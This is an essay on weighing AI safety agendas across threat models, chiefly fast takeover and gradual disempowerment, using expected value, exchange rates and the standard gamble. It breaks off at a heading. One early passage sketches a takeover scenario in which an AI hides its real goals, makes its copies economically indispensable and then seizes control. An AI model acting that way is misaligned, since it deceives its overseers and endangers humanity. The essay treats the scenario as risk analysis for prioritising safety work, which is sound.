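# Comparing value across AI threat models when setting safety priorities

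## What credence-weighted prioritization needs

People who fund or carry out work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) have to choose among projects that guard against different catastrophes. One project might make AI systems less likely to seize power by force, while another might keep elected governments in charge of an economy that AI mostly runs. Few people in the field are sure which of these dangers is real. A common response is to estimate how much good each project would do under each account of the danger, multiply each estimate by the probability that the account is right, and fund the project with the highest total. Economists and philosophers call this maximizing expected value, and it works well when all the estimates use the same unit. Help against a violent takeover and help against a slow loss of human influence have no obvious common unit, so it is unclear what the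 total would measure.

A threat model is an account of how AI could lead to catastrophe, including the cause, the path and the outcome. The term comes from computer security, where engineers map how an attacker could compromise a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, similarly describes threat modeling for AI as a structured process for mapping how risks may arise. Shah, in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, divides a threat model into a development model, which explains how people come to build powerful AI, and a risk model, which explains how that AI leads to an existential catastrophe (extinction, or a decline from which humanity's prospects never recover).

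An agenda is a line of safety research or policy work that could receive money or people. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) sorts research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, controlling systems during and after deployment, and making society resilient to the failures that still occur. An agenda from any of these categories can help a great deal against one threat model and hardly at all against another.

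A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Credence in a threat model is different from the probability of a catastrophe. In *Clarifying AI X-risk*, a 2022 post, the safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, asked which threat model would most likely be behind an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI if one occurred, and left open how likely such a catastrophe was. So a person can have a credence of 0.6 that takeover is the right account of the danger and still expect that no takeover will happen. Estimates of the probability of catastrophe vary widely. In 2021 the researcher Joe Carlsmith asked a selection of reviewers for their probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. Their answers ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, according to *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit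 80,000 Hours.

### Fast takeover and gradual disempowerment

In a fast takeover, misaligned AI systems (those whose goals conflict with what developers, users or society intended) seize control abruptly. 80,000 Hours describes one scenario in which developers build a system that can do roughly human-level work and run hundreds of millions of copies of it. The original system has concealed its real goals, which all the copies share. The copies earn money, do research and become so central to the economy that nobody can shut them down without wrecking it. This preparation may be slow, and many people may conclude while the systems wait that the risks have gone away. Then the systems seize control, perhaps with captured weapons, engineered disease or mass manipulation. Humanity either goes extinct or survives in a future that depends entirely on the AI systems' goals. 80,000 Hours regards either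 result as irreversible.

In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without any AI system having to rebel. In 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, the systems follow human directions throughout, but competition pushes people to rely on them. A financial firm hands its trading to AI and beats its rivals, so the rivals do the same. Politicians with AI advisers win elections. Later, a corporate board tries to overrule its AI, which had the better strategy, and the share price plummets. Officials find that they no longer understand the systems behind public services well enough to change them. The argument is that economies and governments serve people tolerably well partly because they depend on human labor, votes and spending, and that this dependence weakens as AI replaces human labor and thinking. People may end up with almost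 no say while remaining alive and even comfortable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as a lasting loss of influence over civilization's course that is compatible with survival and material prosperity. In the most extreme version that 80,000 Hours consider, humanity goes extinct.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls takeover active loss of control, because AI systems themselves undermine human control, and gradual disempowerment passive, because people lose control by relying too much on AI. The end states are harder to separate. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three conditions that a takeover could bring about. Under domination, AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Under incapacitation, people can no longer secure food and shelter or build worthwhile lives. Under disenfranchisement, humanity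 no longer shapes how civilization develops. A violent takeover could plausibly produce all three at once, whereas the milder forms of gradual disempowerment involve only disenfranchisement. Disenfranchisement comes in degrees, but a takeover, at least in the simple version, either succeeds or fails. It is therefore natural to measure work against takeover by how much it changes the probability of one, and work against gradual disempowerment by how much influence it helps people keep. Much of the difficulty in comparing the two comes from this difference in measures.

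A slow path can still end in catastrophe, though. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts "decisive" catastrophes with "accumulative" ones, in which smaller harms from AI wear down society's resilience until some triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse. Even people who accept the same description of an outcome disagree about how bad it would be.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, also disputes whether the gradual scenarios are believable, objecting that they include only feedback that makes matters worse. People in these scenarios slide toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, but historically people have interpreted new technologies, organized around them and fought over them. If Jedlička is right, the main consequence is a lower credence in gradual disempowerment as its proponents describe it. Credence-weighted prioritization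 has to keep that credence separate from how much a given safeguard would be worth if the scenario did unfold.

### The formula

Write p_i for the credence in threat model i, and v_i(a) for the good that agenda a does if threat model i is true. The expected value of the agenda is then

EV(a) = Σ p_i × v_i(a),

where the sum runs over all the threat models. Credence-weighted prioritization ranks agendas by this total. In its simplest form the method treats the threat models as exclusive, so that exactly one is true and the credences add up to 1. This is a simplification. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats deliberate subversion by AI systems and gradual systemic change as routes to the same loss of control, and the world could see some of each. A fuller version could add mixed scenarios as further threat models with credences of their own.

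Risk analysts have long used sums of this kind. Kasirzadeh lists four meanings of the word "risk", one of which is the probability of an event multiplied by its consequence. Kasirzadeh's example is a chatbot that gives wrong medical advice 1% of the time. If the average liability claim is $500,000, the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation. A hospital could add this figure to its expected losses from fire or theft because all are in dollars.

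Scenarios of AI catastrophe have no such unit. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found that work on catastrophic AI risk remains mostly qualitative. Analysts have few methods for assigning probabilities to the scenarios (p in the formula) or for systematically comparing their importance (v), which makes it hard to use the work for deciding what to fund. Forecasters have put a good deal of effort into estimating p, but the shortage of methods for comparing importance would remain even if everybody agreed on the credences.

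### Units matter and zero points do not

The formula only needs v to be on an interval scale with the same units across threat models. The scale does not need a true zero, such as length and weight have.

On an interval scale, ratios of differences have meaning, but the zero and the unit are arbitrary. In Celsius, for example, a rise from 10 to 30 degrees is twice as large as a rise from 10 to 20, and it remains twice as large in Fahrenheit. But 20 degrees Celsius is not "twice as hot" as 10, because the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Multiplying every value by a positive number and then adding a constant converts one interval scale to another.

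Suppose that somebody does this to the values under each threat model separately, and replaces v_i(a) with c_i × v_i(a) + d_i. The new total for agenda a is

Σ p_i × c_i × v_i(a) + Σ p_i × d_i.

The second sum does not mention the agenda. It adds the same amount to every total, so it cannot change which total is highest. The analyst can therefore put the zero wherever is convenient, and can put it in a different place for each threat model. (This holds as long as the choice of agenda leaves the credences alone. That is reasonable here, because funding alignment research may make a takeover less likely, but it does not change whether takeover was the right account of the danger.)

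By contrast, doubling a multiplier c_i has exactly the same effect on the ranking as doubling the credence p_i it multiplies. If every c_i is the same, all the totals scale by the same factor and the order doesn't change, but it can change if they differ. A funder who has carefully worked out a credence of 0.4 for a threat model, but doesn't know how large a unit of value is under that model compared with the others, doesn't yet know how much weight to give it.

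With two threat models, the only missing number is the exchange rate, k, which is the value of one unit of help under one threat model, measured in units of help under the other.

### An example with three agendas

In this example, whose numbers are all invented, a funder has a credence of 0.6 in fast takeover and 0.4 in gradual disempowerment, and can fund one of three equally expensive agendas. The funder measures how much an agenda helps in percentage points of takeover probability removed if fast takeover is the true threat model, and in percentage points of human influence preserved if gradual disempowerment is.

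Agenda A is alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as intended. Most of its benefit comes from reducing the risk of takeover. Agenda B is institutional safeguards. 80,000 Hours mentions several policies that would fit, such as rules requiring human oversight, taxes on AI revenue, and stronger democratic processes. In the example, these do nothing to stop a takeover. Agenda C is monitoring AI systems. It can catch some misbehavior before a takeover and show where people are losing influence, so it helps moderately in both cases.

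Here k is the value of preserving one point of influence, measured in points of takeover probability removed. If k = 0.5, preserving two points of influence is worth as much as removing one point of takeover probability.

| Agenda | Help if fast takeover is true | Help if gradual disempowerment is true | Expected value | k = 0.5 | k = 0.7 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: alignment research | 4 | 1 | 2.4 + 0.4k | **2.60** | 2.68 | 2.80 |
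| B: institutional safeguards | 0 | 10 | 4k | 2.00 | 2.80 | **4.00** |
| C: monitoring of AI systems | 2 | 6 | 1.2 + 2.4k | 2.40 | **2.88** | 3.60 |

The formula gives A an expected value of 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 × k, or 2.4 + 0.4k. A has the highest expected value when k is below 0.6, C when k is between 0.6 and 0.75, and B when k is above 0.75. A and C tie at k = 0.6, with 2.64 each, and C and B tie at k = 0.75, with 3 each. Different credences would change these thresholds.

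The choice of zero point doesn't affect which agenda wins, as expected from the algebra. Suppose people would keep 30% of their influence with no agenda, and the funder records the influence remaining instead of the influence preserved. The scores in the second column of help become 31, 40 and 36. Every total goes up by 0.4 × 30 × k, or 12k, so the winner at each value of k stays the same.

The credences alone do not determine which agenda is best. This funder gives fast takeover a credence of 0.6 and the other threat model 0.4, yet at any k above 0.75 the best option is the one agenda that does nothing about takeover. No agenda in the table beats another under both threat models, so every comparison depends on how the funder weighs one kind of help against the other.

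If the funder adds up the percentage points as they stand, they are still choosing a value for k, namely 1, which picks B. There is no reason to think that a point of influence is worth a point of takeover probability just because both are measured in percentage points. Using a single k also assumes that every point of influence is worth the same, the tenth as much as the first. The expected-value method already makes the corresponding assumption for takeover probability. For influence it is an extra assumption, and a questionable one if losing the last bit of control is worse than losing the first.

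Better forecasting could change the 0.6 and the 0.4, and better research on the agendas could correct the scores. Neither would determine k, the number of points of human influence worth one point of takeover probability.

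## When rival threat models share a scale automatically

If better forecasting can't settle k, one could argue that help against takeover can't be compared with help against gradual disempowerment. The argument has three premises: weighting agendas by credence requires a common unit of value, each threat model has its own unit for help, and nothing fixes the exchange rate between these units. If all three are true, the total in the formula is as meaningless as the sum of 5 kilograms and 3 hours, and credences of 0.6 and 0.4 don't help a funder choose an agenda.

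The premise that weighting requires a common unit is nearly right. It fails when one agenda helps more than its rivals under every threat model, since that agenda is best whatever the units are, but no agenda in the example does this. The funder also doesn't need an exact rate. Agenda C (monitoring) is best for any k between 0.6 and 0.75, so knowing that k lies in this range is enough to decide what to fund.

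### Measures of help and units of value

The premise that each threat model has its own unit is much weaker. It rests on confusing a convenient measure for tracking a danger with the unit in which we ultimately count the harm.

A fruit grower doesn't know whether the spring will bring frost or drought. The grower measures heaters by the degrees of warmth they add and irrigation by the millimeters of water it supplies. If a degree of warmth saves two tonnes of fruit in a frosty year, and 10 millimeters of water save one tonne in a dry year, then a degree is worth 20 millimeters. The rival forecasts are about the weather, not about what fruit is worth, so the grower applies the same view of its worth to both.

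Threat models are mostly like the forecasts. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) defines a threat model as a systematic assessment of particular mechanisms by which AI might lead to catastrophe. Whether a mechanism works is a question of fact, even if a hard one. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, which introduced the concept, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) also argue mainly from factual claims. They observe that workers have received about 60% of US GDP for over a century and that consumer spending makes up about 70% of it, so the economy consists largely of people producing things for other people. They expect AI to push labor's share toward zero, and households to lose spending power unless governments redistribute on an unprecedented scale. An economist could dispute any of these claims without having an opinion about how bad the result would be.

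The main published disagreement about the scenario is also factual, so it is about the credence and not about k. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people who noticed the problem could coordinate to stop it, because companies that profit from replacing workers could use their growing wealth to influence the governments and cultures that might resist. Jedlička thinks this underrates how much people's interpretations can change events. Customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and beliefs about AI could similarly cause upheaval before the technology itself does.

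Harms measured in different ways can also occur within a single threat model. In the polycrisis model, AI causes cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and other harms, which make one another worse until they amount to a catastrophe. Bales's central claim is that, assuming numbers can represent degrees of harm, the combined harm will be much greater than the sum of the harms each would do alone. Applying even this one model requires putting the £92 million cost of the WannaCry attack on Britain's National Health Service on the same scale as lower wages and false beliefs, so the difficulty doesn't come from threat models being rivals.

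One standard of value can also produce an exchange rate that nobody chose directly. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, compares making humanity more likely to survive this century with making the future better if it does survive. MacAskill multiplies the probability of survival by the value of the future given survival, where 100% stands for the best feasible future. Suppose that the probability is 80% and the value is 10%. Raising survival by one percentage point then adds 0.1% of the best feasible future, while raising the value given survival by one point adds 0.8%. One point of quality is therefore worth eight points of survival. The eight follows from the two estimates and from the decision to judge both kinds of work by their effect on the same future. (One can certainly doubt the estimates, and with a value of 50% instead of 10% the rate would fall to 1.6.)

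### The standard gamble

The remaining premise is that nothing fixes the exchange rate. The main reply is that a funder who can say which of two outcomes is better, even when the outcomes are uncertain, has already fixed it. The funder may not have worked out the number, but can do so with a method called the standard gamble.

The method assigns a value of 1 to a good outcome and 0 to a bad one. To value a third outcome between them, the funder compares getting it for certain with a gamble between the other two. The third outcome's value is the chance of the good outcome at which the funder is indifferent between the gamble and the certain outcome. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse define the value of whole futures in this way. On their definition, a near-best future is more than twice as good as another future if a 50–50 gamble between the near-best future and extinction is better than a guarantee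 of the other future.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the theorem behind the method. It assumes that a person's ranking of gambles meets four conditions. The person can rank any two gambles (completeness), and the ranking never runs in a circle (transitivity). If one gamble is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some mixture of the first and third is better than the second, and some other mixture of them is worse (continuity). Mixing each of two gambles with the same third gamble in the same proportions doesn't change their order (independence). If all four conditions hold, one can assign numbers to outcomes so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected value. These numbers form an interval scale, the kind of scale that credence-weighted prioritization needs.

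In the example, let a flourishing future in which people keep all their influence have a value of 1, and extinction a value of 0. Suppose the funder is indifferent between certain disempowerment and a 30% chance of the flourishing future, with extinction otherwise. Disempowerment then has a value of 0.3, so moving from flourishing to disempowerment loses 0.7. If takeover means extinction, moving from flourishing to takeover loses 1, so removing one percentage point of takeover probability is worth 0.01. If value is also linear in influence, so that each point of influence matters equally, preserving one point is worth 0.007. The exchange rate is therefore k = 0.007 / 0.01 = 0.7, and agenda C wins.

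Someone else might be indifferent at 50%. For them, disempowerment is half as bad as extinction, so k is 0.5 and agenda A (alignment research) wins. For someone indifferent at 10%, k is 0.9 and agenda B (institutional safeguards) wins. In general, A wins if the indifference point is above 40%, C if it is between 25% and 40%, and B if it is below 25%. These people can agree on every credence and on what each agenda achieves, and differ only in how bad they think it is to survive without influence.

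The step from the gamble to k relies on two assumptions that the funder can check. The first is that value is linear in influence, so a future in which people keep half their influence should be worth 0.65, halfway between 0.3 and 1. The funder can run a second gamble on that future, and if the answer isn't 0.65, the value of a point of influence depends on how many points people still have. The second is that takeover means extinction. If a takeover were equally likely to cause extinction or to leave survivors in a condition worth 0.3, its expected value would be 0.15 and it would lose 0.85 instead of 1. Then k would be 0.7 divided by 0.85, or about 0.82, and B would win even though nobody's values had changed.

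The funder also has to know what "disempowerment" means in the question. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay wealthy but lose their share of economic influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. A funder who answers 30% for the relative kind could give a very different answer for the absolute kind. A funder who thinks both are possible can value each separately and average the two values, weighted by their probabilities.

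How one asks the question also matters. Moorhouse and MacAskill separate the outcome one should hope for from the action one should choose. Somebody might think that a gamble with a 30% chance of flourishing and a 70% chance of extinction is exactly as good as certain disempowerment, but that nobody may impose that gamble on everyone else. This objection is a moral rule about risking other people's lives, not evidence that the value of disempowerment is above 0.3. So it is more useful to ask which prospect would be better if it came about without anyone choosing it.

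For some people, there may be no k. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that a reasonable moral view might treat some pairs of outcomes as incomparable, which violates completeness. Other people might reject any gamble that includes extinction, however small the chance, which violates continuity. Both problems come from people's values and would remain even if everybody agreed about how AI was going to develop.

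### What choices cannot reveal

However, the gamble puts both threat models on one scale only if a given outcome is worth the same whichever model is true. In decision theory, a state is a way the world might be. Here, the true threat model is fast takeover in one state and gradual disempowerment in the other. Utility is state-dependent if it depends on which state is actual as well as on what the person receives.

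If utility may depend on the state, the funder's choices among agendas reveal only credence multiplied by utility, and don't reveal either factor on its own. Dividing every total in the example by the credence in takeover doesn't change the ranking. What remains is each agenda's help against takeover, plus its help against disempowerment multiplied by

(credence in gradual disempowerment × k) / credence in fast takeover.

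The ranking depends only on this ratio. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4 and k = 0.7, it is 0.28 divided by 0.6, or about 0.467. A funder with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 and a k of about 0.467 has the same ratio. This second funder's totals for A, B and C are about 2.23, 2.33 and 2.40, each five-sixths of the original funder's 2.68, 2.80 and 2.88. The two funders would rank every possible agenda in the same order, so an observer could not tell from their funding choices which funder held which credences and k.

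Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives a short general proof. Suppose a person assigns probability p to a state and utility u to an outcome in it. If we replace p with any other positive probability q, and u with u × p/q, the product is still p × u. If we do this for every state, with new probabilities that add up to 1, all the expected values stay the same and so does every choice.

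People often have good reasons for state-dependent utility. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) works through a numerical version of an example from letters between the economist Robert Aumann and the statistician Leonard Savage. An illness has paralyzed a man who may or may not recover. His wife is indifferent between buying and not buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralyzed. If a dollar is worth the same to her in either case, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovering. But she may value money more if he recovers and they can spend it together. If a dollar is worth twice as much to her in that case, her indifference implies that she thinks his chance of recovering is only about 82%. An observer who doesn't know how she values money in each case can't work out what she believes.

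The problem arises even when a person has no visible reason, such as a sick husband, to value money differently in different states. Savage showed in 1954 that if a person's choices obey certain axioms, those choices can be explained by one probability for each event and a utility that doesn't vary with the state. Decision theorists took this to mean that choices reveal beliefs. In 1990 Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed that the probability is unique only if we assume that utility doesn't vary with the state, and that choices satisfying all of Savage's axioms don't establish that assumption.

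Their example involves two currencies. Baccelli retells it with two states and unnamed currencies, which we can call dollars and euros. A dollar is worth one euro if it is strong and half a euro if it is weak. A gambler is indifferent between winning a dollar if the dollar is strong and winning a dollar if it is weak. An observer who assumes that a dollar has the same utility in both states concludes that the gambler considers them equally likely. A second observer assumes this about euros instead. This observer sees the gambler as indifferent between one euro if the dollar is strong and half a euro if it is weak, and concludes that the gambler gives the strong state a probability of 1/3 and the weak state 2/3. Both observers predict all the same choices. They disagree about the gambler's beliefs only because they make different assumptions about which currency has the same utility in both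 states.

The funder's standard gamble relies on a similar convention, that the difference in value between extinction and flourishing is the same under both threat models.

This is a smaller problem for a funder who only wants to rank agendas, since the ratio is enough for that. New evidence need not be a problem either. Suppose both funders learn something they agree is twice as likely if gradual disempowerment is the true threat model. The ratio doubles for each of them, from 0.467 to 0.933, and both switch to agenda B.

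The two funders choose differently if they both adopt someone else's credences, such as a forecasting panel's probability of 0.5 for each threat model. The funder with k = 0.7 then switches to B, which scores 3.5 against 3.1 for C. The funder with k = 0.467 already had these credences and stays with C. So anyone who plans to combine published forecasts with their own values needs to know k itself.

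Separating credence from value also shows whether a disagreement is about facts or values. Mononen, in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, gives the example of a government that wants people to smoke less or wear seat belts. It should make the change easier if people find quitting hard or seat belts uncomfortable, and inform them if they underestimate the danger. Similarly, a better forecast could bring together two funders who support different agendas if they disagree about the facts, but it wouldn't resolve a disagreement about how much human influence matters.

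### Separating credence from value

The most direct remedy is to ask people about hypothetical choices as well as actual ones. *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (Karni and Schmeidler, 1980) uses hypothetical lotteries in which each prize is paired with a state. Its example is a football fan who can watch a game in an open stadium or at home on television. If the forecast gives a 15% chance of rain, going to the stadium is a lottery with a 15% chance of watching there in the rain and an 85% chance of doing so in good weather. The fan can say in advance how likely rain would have to be for television to be the better choice.

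Karni and Schmeidler also need the fan to compare lotteries with different chances of rain, and even to say whether sitting in the stadium in the rain is better than sitting at home in the sunshine. These answers give a utility for each combination of prize and state, all on one scale. A consistency axiom then links the hypothetical answers to real choices. Roughly, if two options differ only in what happens when it rains, the fan must rank them the same way in hypothetical and real choices. If this axiom holds and the fan cares which prize they get in each state, only one set of probabilities fits.

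The authors admit that it is hard to imagine anyone really facing a choice between rain in the stadium and sunshine at home. They still think the comparison makes sense, because people sometimes choose between different probabilities of the same state. For example, a traveler who cancels a flight in bad weather and goes by land changes the probabilities of living to various ages.

The standard gamble becomes a lottery of this kind if each future is paired with a threat model. The funder can set flourishing at 1 and extinction at 0 in a world where takeover was the real danger. The funder then uses the same scale to value flourishing and disempowerment in a world where gradual disempowerment was the real danger. If those values are 1 and 0.3, k is 0.7, and the funder hasn't had to assume that the scales match.

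Flourishing probably comes out at 1 both times. The wife values money differently in the two states because money does different things for her, and a fuller description of what she gets would include her husband's health. A description of a whole future can already include everything that might matter. Extinction doesn't seem worse, or flourishing better, merely because one account of the danger from AI is correct rather than another. So state-independence is a more reasonable assumption about complete futures than about sums of money, although choices alone can't prove it.

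Economists have looked for remedies that don't depend on hypothetical questions, but these suit the funder less well. One uses cases in which people can influence which state occurs, since their effort shows how much they prefer it. Some theorists have held that this is the only way to recover beliefs from choices, though Baccelli disputes that. The funder can't use this remedy because choosing an agenda has no effect on which threat model is true. Another remedy works only for people who don't maximize expected utility. In Mononen's simplest case, a person who has no idea how likely an injury is judges every insurance policy by its worst outcome. If they buy full insurance, their choice shows that they would be equally well off injured or healthy, which connects the utility scales for the two states. Mononen describes the failure of identification as a knife-edge case that arises because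 expected utility is linear. Credence-weighted prioritization is also linear, so identification fails for a funder who follows it.

A more recent method uses a proxy, a second uncertain event connected to the first. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025), the published version of the paper on the paralyzed man, supposes that he has a 50% chance of receiving an experimental drug and otherwise gets a placebo. His wife cares a great deal about whether he recovers. But once that is settled, she doesn't care which treatment he had, so her bets on the treatment reveal her beliefs about it without distortion.

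Some invented numbers show how this leads back to her belief about recovery. Suppose her bets reveal that if he recovers, she will think it 60% likely that he had the drug, and if he doesn't, 20% likely. She knows that the overall chance of the drug is 50%. If r is her probability that he recovers, then

0.6 × r + 0.2 × (1 − r) = 0.5,

and so r = 0.75. Bayes' rule then gives a 90% chance of recovery with the drug and 60% with the placebo. The 60% is what she would have believed if there had been no trial. The method would fail if she thought that the drug made no difference, because the 60% and the 20% would then be the same number and the equation would tell us nothing about r.

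Tsakas compares proxies to instrumental variables in statistics, because both replace an awkward assumption with one that is easier to defend. A proxy can also be used when the state is already settled but unknown, unlike methods in which people influence the state. Some threat models may fit that description. A suitable proxy for AI would have to be more likely under one threat model than the other, and it could not matter to the funder once the true threat model was known. The result of a sealed laboratory test might qualify. Paying out the bets would be harder, because someone has to establish which threat model was true, and if the evidence is a successful takeover, there may be no one left to pay.

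Most funders don't need a method this elaborate. Economists infer beliefs from choices because many of them prefer not to rely on self-reports. Funders examining their own priorities can ask themselves what they believe, as the funder in the example did with 0.6 and 0.4, and then use gambles to find k.

### Where moral disagreement comes in

When k is still hard to find, the cause may be mismatched measures, unsettled values, or a moral claim built into the threat model. Mismatched measures are the least troubling. A funder may know how good each future would be but not how many points of influence an institutional safeguard preserves, or how those points affect people's lives. In that case, the funder needs better factual estimates of what agendas achieve rather than a theory of how to compare moral views.

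Unsettled values are different. Some funders may not have thought enough about how bad disempowerment would be, and considering a few more gambles might settle their view. Others are torn between moral views. Suppose a funder gives equal credence to a view on which only welfare matters, which puts disempowerment at 0.5, and a view on which self-government matters in itself, which puts it at 0.1. The average is 0.3, which gives k = 0.7 and favors agenda C. But this average assumes that the distance from extinction to flourishing is the same on both views. If it is three times as large on the self-government view, that view gets three times the weight, k rises to 0.8, and agenda B is favored instead. Gambles between futures can't show which weighting is right, because each view ranks them by its own standards. Philosophers face the same problem when they compare value across moral theories,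 and some doubt that it has a solution.

The same problem can arise when a threat model includes a moral claim. Bales defines a threat model in factual terms, but the catastrophe it leads to is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and people with different values will disagree about what that potential is. Kulveit and colleagues write that relative disempowerment would be an enormous loss of human potential even if quality of life never fell below today's level, because people could no longer direct resources toward the ends they choose. A reader could accept all of the paper's predictions and still disagree that this would be an enormous loss.

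MacAskill's category of survival requires a similar judgment. *Better Futures* counts permanent disempowerment, along with extinction, as a failure to survive, but *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, a post introducing the essays, applies this to the case where a "valueless" superintelligence takes control. Moorhouse and MacAskill also allow that a society run by AI systems could be close to the best feasible future if those systems found the right moral view and acted on it. A forecaster estimating how likely humanity is to "survive" in this sense has to predict who will be in control and judge whether what they do with that control has any value.

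A funder can keep the two apart by splitting such a threat model into a prediction and a moral claim. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 that people will gradually lose their influence while remaining comfortable, and a credence of 0.8 that this would be a catastrophe. They might multiply the two and report 0.4 as their credence in gradual disempowerment. If they then also lower k because they aren't sure that comfortable people lose much by losing influence, they have counted the same doubt twice. It is better to use 0.5 as the credence and let the moral doubt affect only k. The prediction then shares a scale with rival predictions, and the problem of comparing moral views arises only for the claim that the loss would be a catastrophe.

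## Units proposed for comparing AI safety agendas

A funder who works out k from gambles has an exchange rate for their own use, but an organization that pools many people's judgments needs a unit they can all apply without each first weighing extinction against disempowerment. The units proposed so far are experts' ratings of importance, the probability of an existential catastrophe, and the share of the best feasible future that humanity achieves. Anyone who compares agendas in one of these units is also choosing a value for k, usually without stating it.

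### Expert ratings

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security, and 53 took part. Respondents chose the categories they knew and scored areas from 1 to 5 by how strongly they agreed with two statements. The first, on importance, was that solving the area's core problems and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic impact. The second, on tractability, was that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. *Expert Survey* multiplies the two average scores to get the area's "promise", which can be at most 25.

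Forecasting how new capabilities emerge as models grow ranked first (21.25). Tests of whether models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons ranked second (20.22), and tests for deception and scheming ranked third (20.19). Oversight and monitoring of AI agents, the closest match to agenda C in the example, ranked fourth (19.70). Debate, an alignment technique in which models criticize each other's reasoning and a human judges the arguments, ranked 32nd (14.35).

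Some of these scores come from very few raters. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and if one of them had answered 3 instead of 5, the area would have dropped to sixth. The score for monitoring is more reliable because it comes from nine raters who mostly agreed. Agenda B (institutional safeguards) is missing because O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left out governance and policy. They also excluded the closest technical area, methods for mitigating power concentration, from the ranking because too few people had rated it.

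The raters probably also differed in what they meant by "importance". Someone worried about takeover might give an area a 5 because it could prevent human extinction, while someone worried about cyberattacks might give another area a 5 because it could prevent a $20 billion loss. Both harms are above the threshold, so the scale does not distinguish between them. Even research that entirely prevented gradual disempowerment might not reduce the risk of severe harm as the survey defines it, because in the comfortable version of that scenario nobody dies and the economy grows.

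The ratings also include the raters' own credences. A person who thinks takeover is unlikely may doubt that alignment research would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, even if they think it would work very well if takeover were the danger. If the funder in the example multiplied that person's rating by 0.6, the probability of the threat model would count twice, once in the rater's estimate and once in the funder's. The formula requires the good an agenda does *if* a threat model is true, so a survey would need separate questions for each threat model.

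Even raters who agree about all this may disagree on how much more a 5 is worth than a 4. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, made an explicit assumption about it. They asked 14 experts at a workshop to rate the importance of projects for advancing AI security, which covers such things as protecting models from theft and containing malicious AI agents. Seven other experts scored the effort each project would take, and the researchers counted the existing efforts to do the same thing. They then calculated

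cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

A national strategy for deterring other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI assets had the highest importance, at 46.89, but a cost-effectiveness of only 0.18. The most cost-effective project was a public hub of AI security resources, with an importance of 8.75 and a cost-effectiveness of 2.29.

Gekker and colleagues calculated those importance scores by replacing the ratings 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 with −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging, to match the wording of the scoring guide. Suppose that half of a panel believes in fast takeover and half in gradual disempowerment. A project that one half rates 5 and the other half rates 1 averages 3 on the original scale and 45 on the converted one. A project that helps in both cases, and that everybody rates 4, averages 4 on the original scale and 10 on the converted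 one, so it ranks above the first project before the conversion and below it afterwards. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion may amplify extreme ratings.

Using the ratings unchanged also requires assumptions. Averaging them assumes that the step from 4 to 5 equals the step from 3 to 4, and multiplying importance by tractability also requires a true zero. If O'Brien and colleagues had numbered the same answers from 0 to 4, evaluation methodology, which came 14th, would have ranked above research on how language models reason, which came 12th. The funder's formula avoids this problem because it never multiplies one value by another.

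In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) told raters in advance which harms to treat as equal. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The 272 experts considered 24 risks over the next five years and, for each risk they knew about, divided 100% probability among five levels of severity. The top level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm such as global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in. Assuming organizations and governments add no new safeguards, the experts' average estimate of the probability of a catastrophic outcome was 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 18.0% for the centralization of power.

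These two percentages resemble what a funder would want to know about takeover and disempowerment, but they are comparable only if the harms in the top level are equally bad. Saeri and colleagues say that authoritarian lock-in may belong closer to 100 million deaths than to one million, which would make it roughly a hundred times worse than the scale implies. They also suspect that raters can picture a security disaster more easily than a gradual social change, which could bias the severity estimates. The five-year horizon probably also leaves out much of any gradual scenario.

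The two surveys' thresholds also imply very different dollar values for a life. One survey equates a million deaths with $100 billion, or $100,000 per life. The survey of research areas equates 100 deaths with $10 billion, or $100 million per life, a thousand times more. Raters who follow the thresholds are using these values, even though neither team meant its thresholds as prices.

AI companies' safety policies don't supply a better scale. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many of their thresholds used words such as "severe" without any measurable condition.

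### Probability of catastrophe

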